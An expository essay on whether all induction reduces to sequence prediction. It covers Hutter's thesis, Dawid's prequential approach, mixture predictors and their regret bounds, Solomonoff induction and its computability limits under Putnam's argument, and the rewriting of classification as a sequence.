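# Does induction reduce to sequence prediction, and does prediction require a true causal model?

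## What does it mean to say that induction is sequence prediction?

Induction is reasoning from observed cases to unobserved ones, or to general laws. If bread has always nourished someone, they expect the next loaf to nourish them too, and may conclude that bread of this sort is nourishing in general. The example comes from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction*, which traces the question of what justifies such reasoning to David Hume's *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739). Statisticians and computer scientists tend to ask instead how to do induction well. Some of them hold that every inductive problem amounts to seeing the beginning of a sequence and predicting what comes next.

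The computer scientist Marcus Hutter states the thesis without qualification in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (2003): "All induction problems can be phrased as sequence prediction tasks." His easy cases are weather forecasts, stock prices and the number series in IQ tests, but he also includes sorting objects into classes. Forecasters commonly fit a model to the data and then compute a forecast from the model. Hutter proposes to go straight from the data x₁ … xₙ₋₁ to a forecast of xₙ. He says this avoids several problems, including that of separating noise from useful data.

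*Inductive Reasoning and Kolmogorov Complexity* (Li and Vitanyi, 1992) gives the example of fitting a polynomial to n measurements, each slightly off. A polynomial of degree n − 1 can pass through every point exactly, but because it also fits the errors, it will most likely not help predict the next point. A modeller therefore has to decide how much of the variation in the data is real and how much is error. On Hutter's view, a predictor never has to make that decision.

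### The terms of the thesis

*Sequence prediction* means giving probabilities for the next item in a sequence after each observation. For example, a forecaster who records each day as dry (0) or rainy (1) might see 0, 1, 1 and give a 70 percent chance of rain the next day, then forecast again after seeing that day's weather. *Classification* means assigning a label to a given input after seeing labelled examples, as when a mushroom picker sees forty specimens marked edible or poisonous and then labels the forty-first.

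*Loss* is the penalty for a prediction once the outcome is known. The simplest version is 1 for a wrong guess and 0 for a right one. *Log loss*, which suits probability forecasts better, is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. If it rains, the loss is 1 bit for a forecaster who gave rain a probability of 1/2, 3 bits for one who gave it 1/8, and about 0.19 bits for one who gave it 7/8.

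The *generating process* is whatever produces the data, described as a probability distribution over sequences. Suppose each day's weather repeats the previous day's with probability 0.8. *Noise* is the part of the data that a model treats as random. Here the structure is the tendency of the weather to repeat, and the noise is the changes that occur on one day in five. A forecaster who knows this process exactly still has a loss of 0.32 bits when the weather repeats and 2.32 bits when it changes, which averages 0.72 bits a day. A forecaster who always gives a probability of one half loses 1 bit a day. The second forecaster's *regret* relative to the first is the difference between their total losses, which averages 0.28 bits a day. Good prediction therefore means a loss close to the lowest the data allow, which can be well above zero. What counts as noise also depends on the model, since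 someone with a satellite picture could predict many of the changes.

A *causal model* says which variables depend on which, and so what would happen if someone set one of them from outside. For example, falling air pressure lowers a barometer's reading and also brings rain, but the reading doesn't cause the rain. An *intervention*, written do(X = x), means setting a variable rather than observing its value. Observing a low reading raises the probability of rain, but pushing the needle down by hand, do(reading = low), leaves that probability unchanged. A forecaster who only ever watched the needle could predict rain well for years without knowing that moving it wouldn't affect the rain.

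### Two senses of induction

The thesis's plausibility depends largely on what "induction" means. Li and Vitanyi begin from the dictionary sense, the inference of a general law from particular instances. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents this as the inference from "all the Fs observed so far are G" to "all Fs are G." It also describes a weaker pattern, singular predictive inference, which concludes only that the next F is G.

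The thesis is close to a truism for the weaker pattern, because the next F is the next item of a sequence. The next item is the next one the learner observes, even if the event itself happened long ago. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, treat past events that are discovered only later as future observations, so a historian's guess about the contents of an unopened archive counts as a prediction.

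A general law is harder to fit into sequence prediction, since it is not an item in any sequence, and a predictor can make strong predictions without believing the law. Laplace's rule of succession, an early formula for inductive probabilities, says that after n black ravens and no others, the next raven has a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2) of being black. After 98 black ravens that is 99 percent. Multiplying the successive forecasts gives a probability of (n + 1)/(n + k + 1) that the next k ravens are all black, which is one half for the next 99 and falls towards zero as k grows. So the forecaster is nearly sure that the next raven will be black, but gives zero probability to the law that all ravens in an endless supply are black. Rathmanner and Hutter call this the confirmation problem and treat Laplace's rule as an illustration of it. Hutter argues in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian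 Confirmation* (2007) that a different choice of starting probabilities does allow evidence to confirm universal laws. If he is right, a predictor can come to believe a law, but the belief depends on those starting probabilities, and good forecasts of single ravens do not guarantee it.

Rathmanner and Hutter call the move from specific to general a "somewhat narrow" picture of induction and say they will focus on prediction instead, without claiming to capture the full dictionary sense. Hutter's 2003 text is less consistent. He describes induction as predicting the future from the past, then "more precisely" as finding rules in past data and using them to guess future data, but a few sentences later he recommends skipping the step of learning a model. The most defensible reading is that the thesis concerns forecasts of the unobserved, and that a separate argument must show why general laws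 matter only through the forecasts they yield.

### The argument from decisions

Rathmanner and Hutter argue that, from what they call a purely utilitarian point of view, only the predictions of inductive reasoning matter. All inductive reasoning starts from a history of observations. People can find patterns in that history but cannot change it, whereas predicting future observations lets them choose well. Scientific models are satisfying to have, but scientists keep revising and discarding them.

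Decision theory makes the point exact. Let ρ(x | past) be the probability that a predictor gives to the next item x, and let ℓ(x, y) be the loss from taking decision y when x occurs. Hutter's rule is to choose the y that minimizes the sum of ρ(x | past) · ℓ(x, y) over all x. If carrying an umbrella has a loss of 0.2 and getting wet has a loss of 1, the rule is to carry it whenever the probability of rain exceeds 0.2. The calculation uses that probability but not the theory behind it. Two people with the same forecast and the same losses will therefore make the same choice, even if they have opposite views of meteorology. The forecaster doesn't need to know what the forecast is for either, since a farmer and a picnicker can each apply their own losses to it.

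One objection is that people want to understand things as well as decide. *Why Prediction?*, the opening chapter of a textbook on predictive statistics, replies that a model gives understanding only after extensive validation, which consists mainly in checking predictions. On this view, anyone who announces a model before then has only the illusion of understanding. This is a good argument for testing models by their forecasts, but it leaves open whether a model that passes the test offers anything more than forecasts. The words "purely utilitarian" in Rathmanner and Hutter's version suggest that they knew this.

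The argument has a gap that matters more here. Even if models are worth only the predictions they yield, it does not follow that anyone can get those predictions without them. A cook who cares only about the meal may still need a stove. Whether a predictor needs a model, or a particular kind of model, depends on how prediction works, which the umbrella calculation does not address.

### Dawid's prequential approach

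Hutter takes the idea of skipping the model from the statistician Philip Dawid, who set out the prequential approach (from "predictive" and "sequential") in *Present Position and Potential Developments* (1984). Dawid describes the procedure in the lecture slides *Fundamentals of Prequential Analysis*. The statistician forecasts each data point after seeing only the earlier ones, then looks at it before forecasting the next. At the end, the statistician judges the whole string of forecasts against the whole string of outcomes. The data need no natural order, as long as the statistician can arrange them in a sequence.

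Because every forecast comes before its outcome, no observation can help to predict itself, as often happens when a statistician tests a model on the data used to fit it and gets flattering results. Dawid also treats the forecaster as a black box, ignoring whether the theory inside is true or beautiful. Dawid and Vovk (1999), in *Prequential probability*, formalize this as the weak prequential principle, which requires that a measure of a forecaster's success depend only on the forecasts issued and the outcomes that followed. Calibration is one such measure. Over a long run, the average forecast probability of rain should match the proportion of days on which it rained, both overall and on suitably chosen subsets of days. Another is total loss, which Dawid and Vovk compute from the decisions that the forecasts imply, much as in the umbrella case.

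A forecaster can do well on such measures without any model. Dawid and Vovk mention a weather forecaster whose daily probabilities may not come from any fixed strategy. *Conformal Prediction = Bayes?* (2025) similarly cautions that good calibration does not by itself guarantee a single coherent probability distribution behind the forecasts.

An example in Dawid's slides shows that a wrong model can give good forecasts. The example is a set of normally distributed quantities in which every pair has the same correlation, and readings from a measuring instrument can illustrate it. Suppose each reading is the sum of the true value, an offset fixed by chance when the instrument was made, and a fresh error. Readings from one instrument cannot separate the true value from the offset, however many there are. The standard estimate of the mean approaches the sum of the two, and the standard estimate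 of the correlation is zero whatever the correlation really is. Yet the forecast built from these estimates is close to the best possible, because the next reading depends on the sum of the true value and the offset, not on how much each contributes.

But Hutter asks for more than Dawid does. Some of the forecasting systems in Dawid's slides refit a statistical model after each observation, and others average over many models. Dawid's rule is about how to *assess* a forecaster, so it also applies to forecasters that use models. When Hutter writes that the prequential approach skips the learning of a model, he treats a rule for assessing forecasts as advice on how to make them. *Why Prediction?* takes a position in between, putting prediction first and allowing modelling once the predictions are good.

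### Four claims in one thesis

The thesis runs together several claims that could be true or false independently:

1. One can write every inductive problem as a sequence whose next item is the answer.
2. One good predictor, the same for every problem, then solves it.
3. That predictor need not separate noise from structure or find the true model.
4. It need not know what causes what.

Claim 1 is about how inductive problems can be represented. An inductive problem with no next item to predict would refute it, and so would a rewriting that loses part of the original problem. *Why Prediction?* makes a comparable claim for statistics, treating model identification, decision making and questions about populations as prediction problems. It acknowledges that the category of questions about populations is vague and that it has no general method for converting them. Even if Claim 1 is true, a simple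 formulation does not imply a simple solution, as Rathmanner and Hutter point out. For example, predicting the stock market is still hard after its history has been written as a sequence.

Whether a single predictor can predict the next term of sequences in general is a mathematical question. Hutter's candidate is the Solomonoff predictor, which averages over all computable ways of generating a sequence and gives more weight to shorter programs. Setting aside computational issues, he declares the problem of sequence prediction solved "in a universal way" because theorems limit the predictor's loss. Those computational issues are serious, since no computer can calculate the predictor's forecasts exactly. The theorems also assume that the process generating the sequence is computable.

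The words "need not" in claim 3 could mean that nobody has to carry out the separation as its own step, or that the finished predictor contains nothing that corresponds to it. Hutter's text supports only the first, weaker reading, because the predictor he describes ends up with something very like a model even though it skips the search for one. He writes that the Solomonoff predictor, after the first few digits of a number such as π, "recognizes the structure of the sequence", and he reports a theorem by its inventor, Ray Solomonoff, that the predictor's probabilities converge to those of the true process.

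Claim 4 goes beyond what Hutter says about induction, though it is an easy next step for anyone who accepts claim 3. It needs separate treatment because a model can be true, in the sense of giving the correct probability distribution over sequences, without determining what causes what. If we record only barometer readings and rain, the same frequencies fit both the hypothesis that low readings cause rain and the hypothesis that a third factor causes both. The hypotheses differ only in what they predict will happen when somebody moves the barometer's needle.

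Hutter himself limits the thesis, writing that active systems, such as those for game playing and optimization, cannot be reduced to induction systems. This is because a chess player's move changes what comes next, whereas in the umbrella calculation the probability of rain is the same whatever one decides, since umbrellas do not affect the weather. Hutter therefore develops a second theory for agents, called AIXI, in which the probabilities of future observations depend on the agent's actions. He reports that no active agent can have loss bounds like those for pure prediction.

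*Why Prediction?* takes a looser view and treats choosing the best treatment for a patient as a one-step prediction problem. That works if the forecaster can say what each treatment would do for this patient, including those the patient will not get. Past records may be a poor guide to that. If doctors gave the stronger drug mainly to their sickest patients, it can have the worse record even if it is the better drug.

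## How can a predictor succeed without choosing a model?

Claim 2 promises one good predictor for every problem, and claim 3 adds that it need not find the true model. The usual way to build such a predictor is to keep a whole class of candidate models and average their forecasts. This is a *mixture predictor*. Each model starts with a positive weight, and the weights add up to 1. In every round the forecaster then does four things:

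1. Take each model's probabilities for the next item and average them, using the weights.
2. Announce the average as the forecast, then look at the item.
3. Multiply each model's weight by the probability that the model gave to that item.
4. Divide all the weights by their sum, so that they add up to 1 again.

Steps 3 and 4 are Bayes's rule for updating beliefs on evidence. Someone who thinks exactly one of the models is true can read the weights as degrees of belief. The arithmetic is the same for someone who thinks all the models are false, who can read the weights as a record of past success.

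### Two coins

Suppose two models of a coin each start with a weight of one half. Model A gives heads (1) a probability of 0.8 on every toss, and model B gives it 0.5. The tosses come out 1, 1, 0, 1.

| Toss | Weight of A | Forecast for 1 | Outcome | Loss (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.650 | 1 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 0.615 | 0.685 | 1 | 0.55 |
| 3 | 0.719 | 0.716 | 0 | 1.81 |
| 4 | 0.506 | 0.652 | 1 | 0.62 |
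| 5 | 0.621 | 0.686 | | |

The first two tosses raise A's weight to 0.719. The third is a 0, to which A gave a probability of only 0.2, so the weight falls almost back to one half. The fourth is a 1, which raises the weight to 0.621. The forecast for another 1 is then 0.621 × 0.8 + 0.379 × 0.5, or about 0.686. A forecaster who had picked one of the models would have forecast 0.8 or 0.5 instead.

The mixture's total loss is 3.60 bits, compared with 3.29 bits for model A and 4 bits for model B on the same tosses. Its regret relative to model A, the better model, is therefore 0.31 bits, and the forecaster didn't have to know beforehand which model would do better.

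### The regret bound

The small regret has a mathematical explanation. The probability that a forecaster gives to a whole sequence is the product of its forecasts for the successive items. Logarithms turn products into sums, so the forecaster's total log loss is minus the logarithm of that product. For example, Model A gives 1101 a probability of 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.1024, so its total log loss is −log₂ 0.1024 ≈ 3.29.

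Write μᵢ(x) for the probability that model i gives to the sequence x, and wᵢ for the model's starting weight. The mixture's probability for x, written ξ(x), is the weighted average

ξ(x) = w₁μ₁(x) + w₂μ₂(x) + …

No term in this sum is negative, so the sum is at least as large as any single term: ξ(x) ≥ wᵢμᵢ(x). Taking minus the logarithm of both sides reverses the inequality:

−log₂ ξ(x) ≤ −log₂ μᵢ(x) − log₂ wᵢ

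The left side is the mixture's total loss, and the first term on the right is model i's total loss. The mixture's regret relative to any model in the class is therefore at most minus the logarithm of that model's starting weight. For the two coins, this bound is 1 bit, however many tosses there are. With 1,024 equally weighted models, it is 10 bits, or 0.001 bits per round over 10,000 rounds. Sterkenburg (2026) gives this proof in *Solomonoff Induction* and stresses that the bound holds on *each* sequence of outcomes. The sequence can be random or chosen by an opponent to make prediction difficult, and no model in the class has to be true.

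But a predictor can have low regret and still have high loss. On the alternating sequence 0, 1, 0, 1, … model B loses 1 bit per toss and model A loses more. The mixture also loses about 1 bit per toss forever, although anyone who noticed the alternation would soon lose nothing.

Switching to whichever model has done best so far can lose much more than mixing, although it would have done slightly better on 1101. Suppose the sequence is 0, 1, 1 repeated ten times, and a forecaster starts with A and always switches to the current leader. The forecaster then uses A for every 0, which A predicts badly, and B for every 1, which A would have predicted better. After 30 tosses this forecaster has lost 43.2 bits, compared with 29.7 for model A alone, 30.0 for model B and 29.8 for the mixture. The sequence is contrived, but a forecaster who knows nothing about the source of the data can't rule it out.

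### Experts in place of models

The proof uses nothing about the models except their forecasts, so the models could be human forecasters, rules of thumb or rival computer programs. In the field of *prediction with expert advice*, they are called experts. This fits Dawid's prequential approach, which also treats the forecaster as a black box.

Sterkenburg notes that the mixture's forecasts need not converge on the correct items, even when some expert's do. If an expert's losses shrink towards zero, the regret bound implies that the mixture's *average* loss does too, but the mixture can still make bad forecasts at longer and longer intervals.

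Similar results exist for other kinds of loss, as long as forecasters may hedge. If a method can answer only yes or no, an opponent can make it wrong every time by always choosing the opposite of its answer. If numbers between 0 and 1 are allowed, a forecaster who always says 0.5 is never off by more than 0.5. Schurz (2019), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem*, describes attractivity-weighted meta-induction, which averages the predictions of all the methods a person has access to, with weights based on each method's past success. He reports that no accessible method does better in the long run, whatever the world is like, even if one of the methods belongs to a clairvoyant.

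### When forecasts approach the true probabilities

The regret bound compares the mixture's loss with the losses of the models in it. We have to assume that the generating process is in the model class to conclude that the mixture's forecasts approach the true probabilities.

The statisticians David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved the classic result in 1962. Two people start with different probabilities and watch the same data. Suppose the second person gives a positive probability to every event to which the first does, a condition called *absolute continuity*. Then, with probability 1 according to the first person's probabilities, their forecasts merge. The largest difference between their probabilities for any future event shrinks to zero, whether the event concerns the next item or the whole infinite future. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) describes a two-way version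 of the condition, in which the two people agree about which events have probability zero.

Suppose the first person's probabilities are those of the generating process μ, and the second person's are those of the mixture. If μ is in the class with weight w, the mixture's probability for every event is at least w times μ's, so the condition holds. The mixture's forecasts therefore converge to the true probabilities, except on a set of sequences with probability zero under μ.

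If the process is not in the class, this can fail badly. Suppose the real coin has a probability of 0.65 of landing 1, and the mixture still contains only models A and B. Under the true process, the long-run share of 1s is 65 percent with probability one, but the mixture gives that event probability zero. Model B has a slightly lower expected loss than model A, so nearly all the weight ends up on B, and the forecast settles at 0.5, which is wrong by 0.15. The regret bound still holds, so the mixture never loses more than 1 bit in total beyond model B's loss. But it keeps losing about 0.07 bits more per toss than someone who knows the coin's probability. *Merging and testing opinions* (2014) proves that absolute continuity is essentially necessary for merging, so the assumption cannot be removed altogether.

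*Asymptotic uniqueness in long-term prediction* (2023) points out that Blackwell and Dubins were Bayesians, for whom the theorem is about what the first forecaster *believes* will happen. The paper proves a version with bets in place of beliefs, in which a sceptic has an explicit strategy that wins money against at least one of two forecasters unless their forecasts converge. Two forecasters who keep disagreeing therefore can't both do well against this strategy, even if neither has the true probabilities. The strategy does not identify the bad forecaster in advance.

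If the process is in the class, the regret bound also shows how quickly the forecasts approach the true probabilities. When items are either 0 or 1 and losses are measured with natural logarithms, the expected extra loss in a round is at least twice the squared difference between the forecast and the true probability. The expected extra losses add up to at most ln(1/w), so the expected squared differences add up to at most ½ ln(1/w). *On Semimeasures Predicting Martin-Loef Random Sequences* (2007) states this general form of the bound. If the real coin is either A or B, the expected squared differences add up to at most 0.35, however many tosses there are. An error that stayed at 0.01 would exceed that limit within 3,500 tosses.

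### Laplace's rule as a mixture

Two coins make a very small class. A natural extension is to include every possible bias θ between 0 and 1 and weight them uniformly. The weighted sum then becomes an integral. If n tosses contain k 1s, a coin with bias θ gives the sequence a probability of θᵏ(1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, and the mixture gives it

∫₀¹ θᵏ(1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ᵏ dθ = k!(n − k)! / (n + 1)!

The forecast for another 1 is the probability of the sequence with that 1 added, divided by the probability of the sequence so far:

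[(k + 1)!(n − k)! / (n + 2)!] ÷ [k!(n − k)! / (n + 1)!] = (k + 1)/(n + 2)

This is Laplace's rule of succession. After 1101, it gives another 1 a probability of 4/6, slightly below the two-coin mixture's 0.686. Hutter (2006) recalls in *On the Foundations of Universal Sequence Prediction* that Laplace applied the rule to sunrises. Laplace believed the sun had risen every day for 5,000 years, or 1,826,213 days, so he put the probability that it would not rise the next day at 1 in 1,826,215.

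The regret bound, minus the logarithm of a model's weight, is infinite here because no single bias has positive weight. A counting argument gives a finite bound. There are n!/(k!(n − k)!) sequences of length n with k 1s, and the mixture gives them a total probability of 1/(n + 1), shared equally. A coin of fixed bias also gives these sequences equal probabilities, which total at most 1. The mixture's regret relative to the best bias, even one picked with hindsight, is therefore at most log₂(n + 1) bits, or about 10 bits after 1,000 tosses and 20 after a million. Hutter reports that for most families of models with d adjustable numbers, the expected regret grows as (d/2) log n, so the regret per round still approaches zero.

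### The Solomonoff predictor

Laplace's rule can find the bias of a coin but not much else. On 0, 1, 0, 1, … its forecasts settle near one half. Ray Solomonoff's idea, published in 1964, was to put every regularity that a computer could generate into the class. He takes a universal Turing machine, which is an idealized computer that can run any program, and feeds it the results of fair coin flips as its program. M(x) is the probability that the output begins with x. Since any particular program of ℓ bits comes up with probability 2^(−ℓ),

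M(x) = the sum of 2^(−ℓ(p)) over all programs p whose output begins with x

where the sum leaves out any program that merely adds unneeded bits to a shorter one. The forecast for a 1 after x is M(x1)/M(x). Each additional bit halves a program's weight.

These programs are deterministic, but Hutter reports that M equals, up to a constant factor, a mixture of probabilistic models in which each model μ has weight 2^(−K(μ)). K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of μ, the length in bits of the shortest program that computes its probabilities. By the regret bound, the Solomonoff predictor's total loss exceeds that of any computable model μ by at most K(μ) bits plus a constant.

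Solomonoff's convergence theorem assumes that some computable process μ generates the sequence of 0s and 1s. In the form that Hutter gives,

Σₜ E[(M(0 | past) − μ(0 | past))²] ≤ ½ ln 2 · K(μ)

up to an additive constant. The sum runs over all rounds t = 1, 2, 3, … without end. "Past" stands for the items before round t, and M(0 | past) and μ(0 | past) are the predictor's forecast and the true probability that the next item is 0. E is the average over the pasts that μ might produce, each counted according to its probability. The factor ln 2 is about 0.693 and converts bits into natural logarithms. The right side is the earlier limit ½ ln(1/w) with w = 2^(−K(μ)).

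If the shortest program for μ has 100 bits, the right side is about 35. Leaving the constant aside, the expected number of rounds in which the forecast is wrong by more than 0.1 is then below 3,500. The theorem doesn't bound when the last of these rounds occurs. For sequences without randomness, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) bounds the total number of wrong guesses by about 1.4 times the length in bits of a program that generates the sequence. If a 1,000-bit program can print the binary digits of π, a predictor of those digits would make at most about 1,400 mistakes.

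The Solomonoff predictor's forecasts also support good decisions. For losses between 0 and 1, such as those in the umbrella example, let L be the expected total loss of someone who knows μ and chooses optimally. Hutter shows that acting on the predictor's forecasts instead adds at most 2 ln 2 · K(μ) + 2√(L · ln 2 · K(μ)) to the expected total loss. L can't exceed the number of rounds n, so the expected extra loss per round falls at least as fast as 1/√n.

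All this holds with probability 1, so exceptions are possible, but together they have probability zero. *Universal Convergence of Semimeasures on Individual Random Sequences* constructs a universal predictor and a sequence that is random by a strict standard (Martin-Löf randomness), on which the predictor's forecasts do not converge to the true probabilities.

### Keeping every theory

Hutter introduces this approach through Occam's razor, which he takes as the advice to predict with the simplest theory consistent with the observations. The formula for M instead averages over all programs except those whose output contradicts the data. Hutter acknowledges this in his 2006 paper by adding a principle he credits to Epicurus, which is to keep every explanation that is consistent with the data.

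Early in a sequence, many programs of similar length fit the data but disagree about the next item. Using only the shortest would give a confident forecast that the data don't yet support, whereas averaging over all of them reflects the disagreement. This supports the weaker reading of claim 3, since the predictor's average includes every computable model.

Sterkenburg doubts that simplicity explains M's success. M converges because it gives every computable model a positive weight, and any other positive weights would also guarantee convergence. Hutter would answer that the weights affect how fast M converges. He shows that, for any process, no other weighting that a short program can compute improves the bound by more than a constant. That is an advantage over carelessly chosen weightings. But "short" means short for a particular universal machine, and changing the machine changes which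 models count as simple. Any weighting of infinitely many models also has to favour some over others, since infinitely many equal positive weights can't add up to 1.

### Putnam's diagonal argument

In 1963, the philosopher Hilary Putnam showed that any such construction is limited, because no computable method can eventually detect every computable pattern. He was arguing against Rudolf Carnap's inductive logic, a programme to find formal rules for how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis. Putnam held that a universal method should detect all of these patterns, and that it should be computable because otherwise nobody could follow it.

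For any computable predictor, a program can generate a sequence that the predictor predicts badly. Before each round, the program computes the predictor's forecast and outputs whichever of 0 and 1 has the lower probability, or 0 if they are equally likely. The sequence is computable because the predictor is. The predictor gives the actual item a probability of at most one half in every round, so it loses at least 1 bit each time. Another predictor that runs the same program predicts every item correctly and loses nothing.

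The sequence that defeats Laplace's rule is simply 0, 1, 0, 1, and so on. The rule starts by giving 1 a probability of 1/2, so the first item is 0. It then gives 1 a probability of 1/3, so the second item is 1. That returns the probability to 1/2, so the next item is 0 again.

By the regret bound, a mixture over all computable predictors has a total loss at most a constant greater than that of any computable predictor, on every sequence. The mixture also meets Putnam's demand to detect every computable pattern, so his argument implies that it is not computable. Computing it would require a list of exactly those programs that always deliver a forecast. No program can produce that list, because no general procedure can tell which programs will get stuck.

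### Solomonoff and Levin's way out, and its price

Leonid Levin made Solomonoff's theory rigorous around 1970, and his version appears to escape Putnam's argument. It includes programs that print a few digits and then run forever without printing another, so the probabilities of a 0 and a 1 as the next item can add up to less than 1. Because these programs are included, nobody has to separate them from the rest, and a computer can list them all. Levin also relaxes the demand for computability. A computer need only be able to approach each M(x) from below, with estimates that rise towards the true value, even if we can never tell how far away they are. M meets this weaker standard, so it belongs to the class of models that it averages.

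Sterkenburg argues that the escape fails. The weaker standard applies to M(x), the probability of a whole sequence, but a forecast is the ratio M(x1)/M(x), and when the estimates of both parts keep rising, the estimated ratio can go up or down. He proves with a second diagonal argument that no program can approach the forecasts from below. Suppose one could. We could then use its estimates to compute a sequence by writing 1s until the estimated probability of another 1 exceeds one half, writing a 0, and repeating these steps forever. The estimate must exceed one half eventually each time, because a sequence that continued with only 1s would be computable, and M's forecasts converge to the correct values on every computable sequence. But the sequence we built is also computable, and M gives 1 a probability above one half before every 0, so its forecasts don't converge to the correct values,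 which is a contradiction.

A computer can still produce estimates of each forecast that eventually settle, but with no sign of when they have settled. Anyone using these estimates would have to decide in every round when to stop computing. If a program can make that decision, the whole procedure is a computable predictor, and Putnam's argument applies to it. Otherwise, the forecasts could not be used in practice. If computability is given up altogether, Sterkenburg sees no reason to prefer Levin's version to the plain mixture over computable models, which gives proper probabilities and rests on a more natural assumption about the data.

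Hutter concedes that practitioners can only approximate the Solomonoff predictor, but thinks it can serve them as a "gold standard." Sterkenburg replies that any computable method counts as an approximation to it for a suitable choice of universal machine and time limit, so the advice to approximate it excludes nothing. Every approximation also loses the one property that made the predictor attractive, success on all computable patterns. Hutter admits that forecasts for short sequences can be arbitrary because they depend on the machine. He proposes putting existing scientific knowledge in front of the data, so that the sequence becomes long and the choice of machine matters less. This may well help with reasonable machines, but Sterkenburg's objection then returns in another form, because someone has to say which machines are reasonable, and the theorems apply equally to all of them.

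Claim 2 therefore holds only in a weaker form. One predictor does at most a constant worse than any computable predictor, but nobody can run it, and every predictor that people can run fails on some simple patterns.

### The remaining inductive assumption

The convergence theorem assumes that a computable process generates the data. Hutter considers this assumption mild because the class of such processes includes all of today's valid physical theories. Sterkenburg replies that it is still an assumption about nature, and hard to evaluate. The regret bound offers some protection if the assumption is false. Suppose a coin's bias is a number that no program can compute. The estimates from Laplace's rule still converge to the bias, and because the rule is computable, the Solomonoff predictor's total loss can exceed the rule's by at most a constant.

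The regret bound holds for any data, but it guarantees a low loss only if some model in the class has a low loss. *No-free-lunch theorems* cover cases where no model can be expected to have one. Suppose all sequences of ten 0s and 1s are equally probable. Schurz shows that every method that predicts either 0 or 1 for each item then has the same probability of getting any given number of items right. Each method gets all ten right on exactly one of the 1,024 possible sequences and exactly five right on 252, whether it follows past patterns or bets against them. This is because half of the continuations of any past start with a 1, so the past gives no information about the next item.

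Schurz points out that treating all sequences as equally probable, which may look neutral, amounts to certainty that the data are patternless coin flips. Laplace's rule comes from treating all long-run *frequencies* as equally probable, which looks just as neutral and makes learning possible. The Solomonoff predictor uses fair coin flips to generate programs instead of data, and Hutter says this defeats the negative conclusions of the no-free-lunch theorems. It does so by favouring sequences that short programs can generate. Each of these choices is an assumption about the world made before any data arrive.

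Schurz concludes that, without such a bet, nobody can show in advance that induction is reliable. He defends induction as the best option available. The case for averaging the predictions of different methods, weighted by their success, doesn't depend on the world being orderly. Inductive methods have been the most successful so far, so the average now favours them. If another method overtook them, the weights would shift to it.

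## Can classification be rewritten as sequence prediction?

Classification is a natural test for claim 1, that one can write every inductive problem as a sequence whose next item is the answer. A mushroom picker with forty labelled specimens wants a label for the forty-first, and the specimens need not come in any particular order. Rathmanner and Hutter turn the problem into a sequence by interleaving the inputs x₁, x₂, … with their labels c₁, c₂, …. The question is then what comes next in

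x₁ c₁ x₂ c₂ … xₙ cₙ xₙ₊₁ ?

Suppose the picker records three yes-or-no features of each mushroom (red cap, white gills, ring on the stem), then writes 1 if it is poisonous and 0 if it is edible. Three labelled mushrooms and a new one might give 110 1, 001 0, 111 1, 011 ?, which becomes 110100101111011? without the spaces and commas. Every input here has three bits, so the forecaster can tell inputs from labels. Inputs of varying length, such as film files, need a code that shows where each one ends.

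Regression, which predicts numbers instead of classes, works the same way. The predictor doesn't output an explicit function from inputs to outputs, but you can find the function's value at x by putting x at the end of the sequence. A picker who never finds out whether later guesses were right can also put each new mushroom after the same forty specimens and get a separate forecast for it.

Claim 1 therefore holds for classification, at least in notation. Rathmanner and Hutter also conclude that the Solomonoff predictor performs so well that classification needs no separate theoretical treatment. That conclusion depends on whether the predictor's guarantees carry over to the labels.

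### The cost of including the inputs

A predictor of the interleaved sequence has to predict the next mushroom's features as well as its label, although the picker only needs the label. Solomonoff's convergence theorem bounds the predictor's total error by the complexity of the process that generates the whole sequence, including the features, even though classification only requires the labels to follow a rule.

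Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026), in *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification*, give the example of telling black-and-white films from colour films. The rule is fairly simple, but any realistic probability distribution over films would be very complex, and it isn't clear what "realistic" would mean. Suppose a 100-bit program can apply the rule, but the shortest program for the process that generates the films has a million bits. The theorem limits the expected sum of squared errors to about 350,000, compared with 35 for a 100-bit process. This limit covers errors on films and labels together, so it doesn't rule out many errors on the labels. If no computable process generates the films, the theorem doesn't apply.

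In *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits*, Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane (2011) reduce the problem to a very simple case. Every odd-numbered bit is arbitrary, and every even-numbered bit copies the one before it, as in 00 11 00 00 11 00. The odd bits represent inputs and the even bits represent labels. A child would soon learn to predict the copies, and they ask whether the Solomonoff predictor would too.

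If the odd bits are fair coin flips, Solomonoff's theorem already implies that the predictor soon learns the pattern, because flipping a coin and copying the result is a computable process with a short program. The theorem also covers odd bits that a short program computes, such as the binary digits of π. The difficult cases are those where no computable process, random or deterministic, generates the odd bits.

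The regret bound doesn't settle these cases. Consider a model that gives each odd bit a probability of one half and is certain of each copy. It loses exactly 1 bit per pair, so the Solomonoff predictor's total loss is at most 1 bit per pair plus a constant. But that limit applies to the odd and even bits together. If the predictor lost only 0.6 bits on each odd bit, the bound would still allow a loss of 0.4 bits on each copy.

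### Learning the copies

Lattimore and colleagues show that the predictor does learn the copies, provided that it uses normalized forecasts. M's probabilities for a 0 and a 1 can add up to less than 1, because some programs stop printing. Normalizing means dividing each by their sum, which makes the forecast for a 1 after x

M(x1) / (M(x0) + M(x1))

instead of M(x1)/M(x). The result covers much more than copying. Take any computable rule that, for each possible past, either predicts the next bit or abstains. If the rule is right every time it makes a prediction on some sequence, and makes infinitely many, the normalized forecasts for those bits converge to certainty. The other bits can be anything at all.

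The proof compares programs that continue the past with the right bit and programs that continue it with the wrong one. A computer that has the rule can stop a program as soon as its output breaks the rule. Each rule-breaking program therefore amounts to a program that prints one finite string and halts. Changing the last bit of the string alters the length of such a program by at most a constant, so the rule-breaking programs have about as much weight as programs that print the correct string and halt. Many other programs print the correct string and keep going. As the string gets longer, the programs that halt at its end make up a vanishing share of the total weight, and so do the rule-breaking ones.

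Without normalization, the forecasts can fail to converge. Lattimore and colleagues construct a sequence of copied bits on which M's probability for the correct copy keeps dropping below some fixed number less than 1. This surprised them, since earlier theorems about M did not depend on normalization. The failure is mild in practice because M assigns the missing probability to the sequence stopping, not to the wrong bit. Someone who always picks the more probable of 0 and 1 will still eventually get every copy right. Bauwens and Kuznetsov suspect that the failure occurs for some versions of M and not for others.

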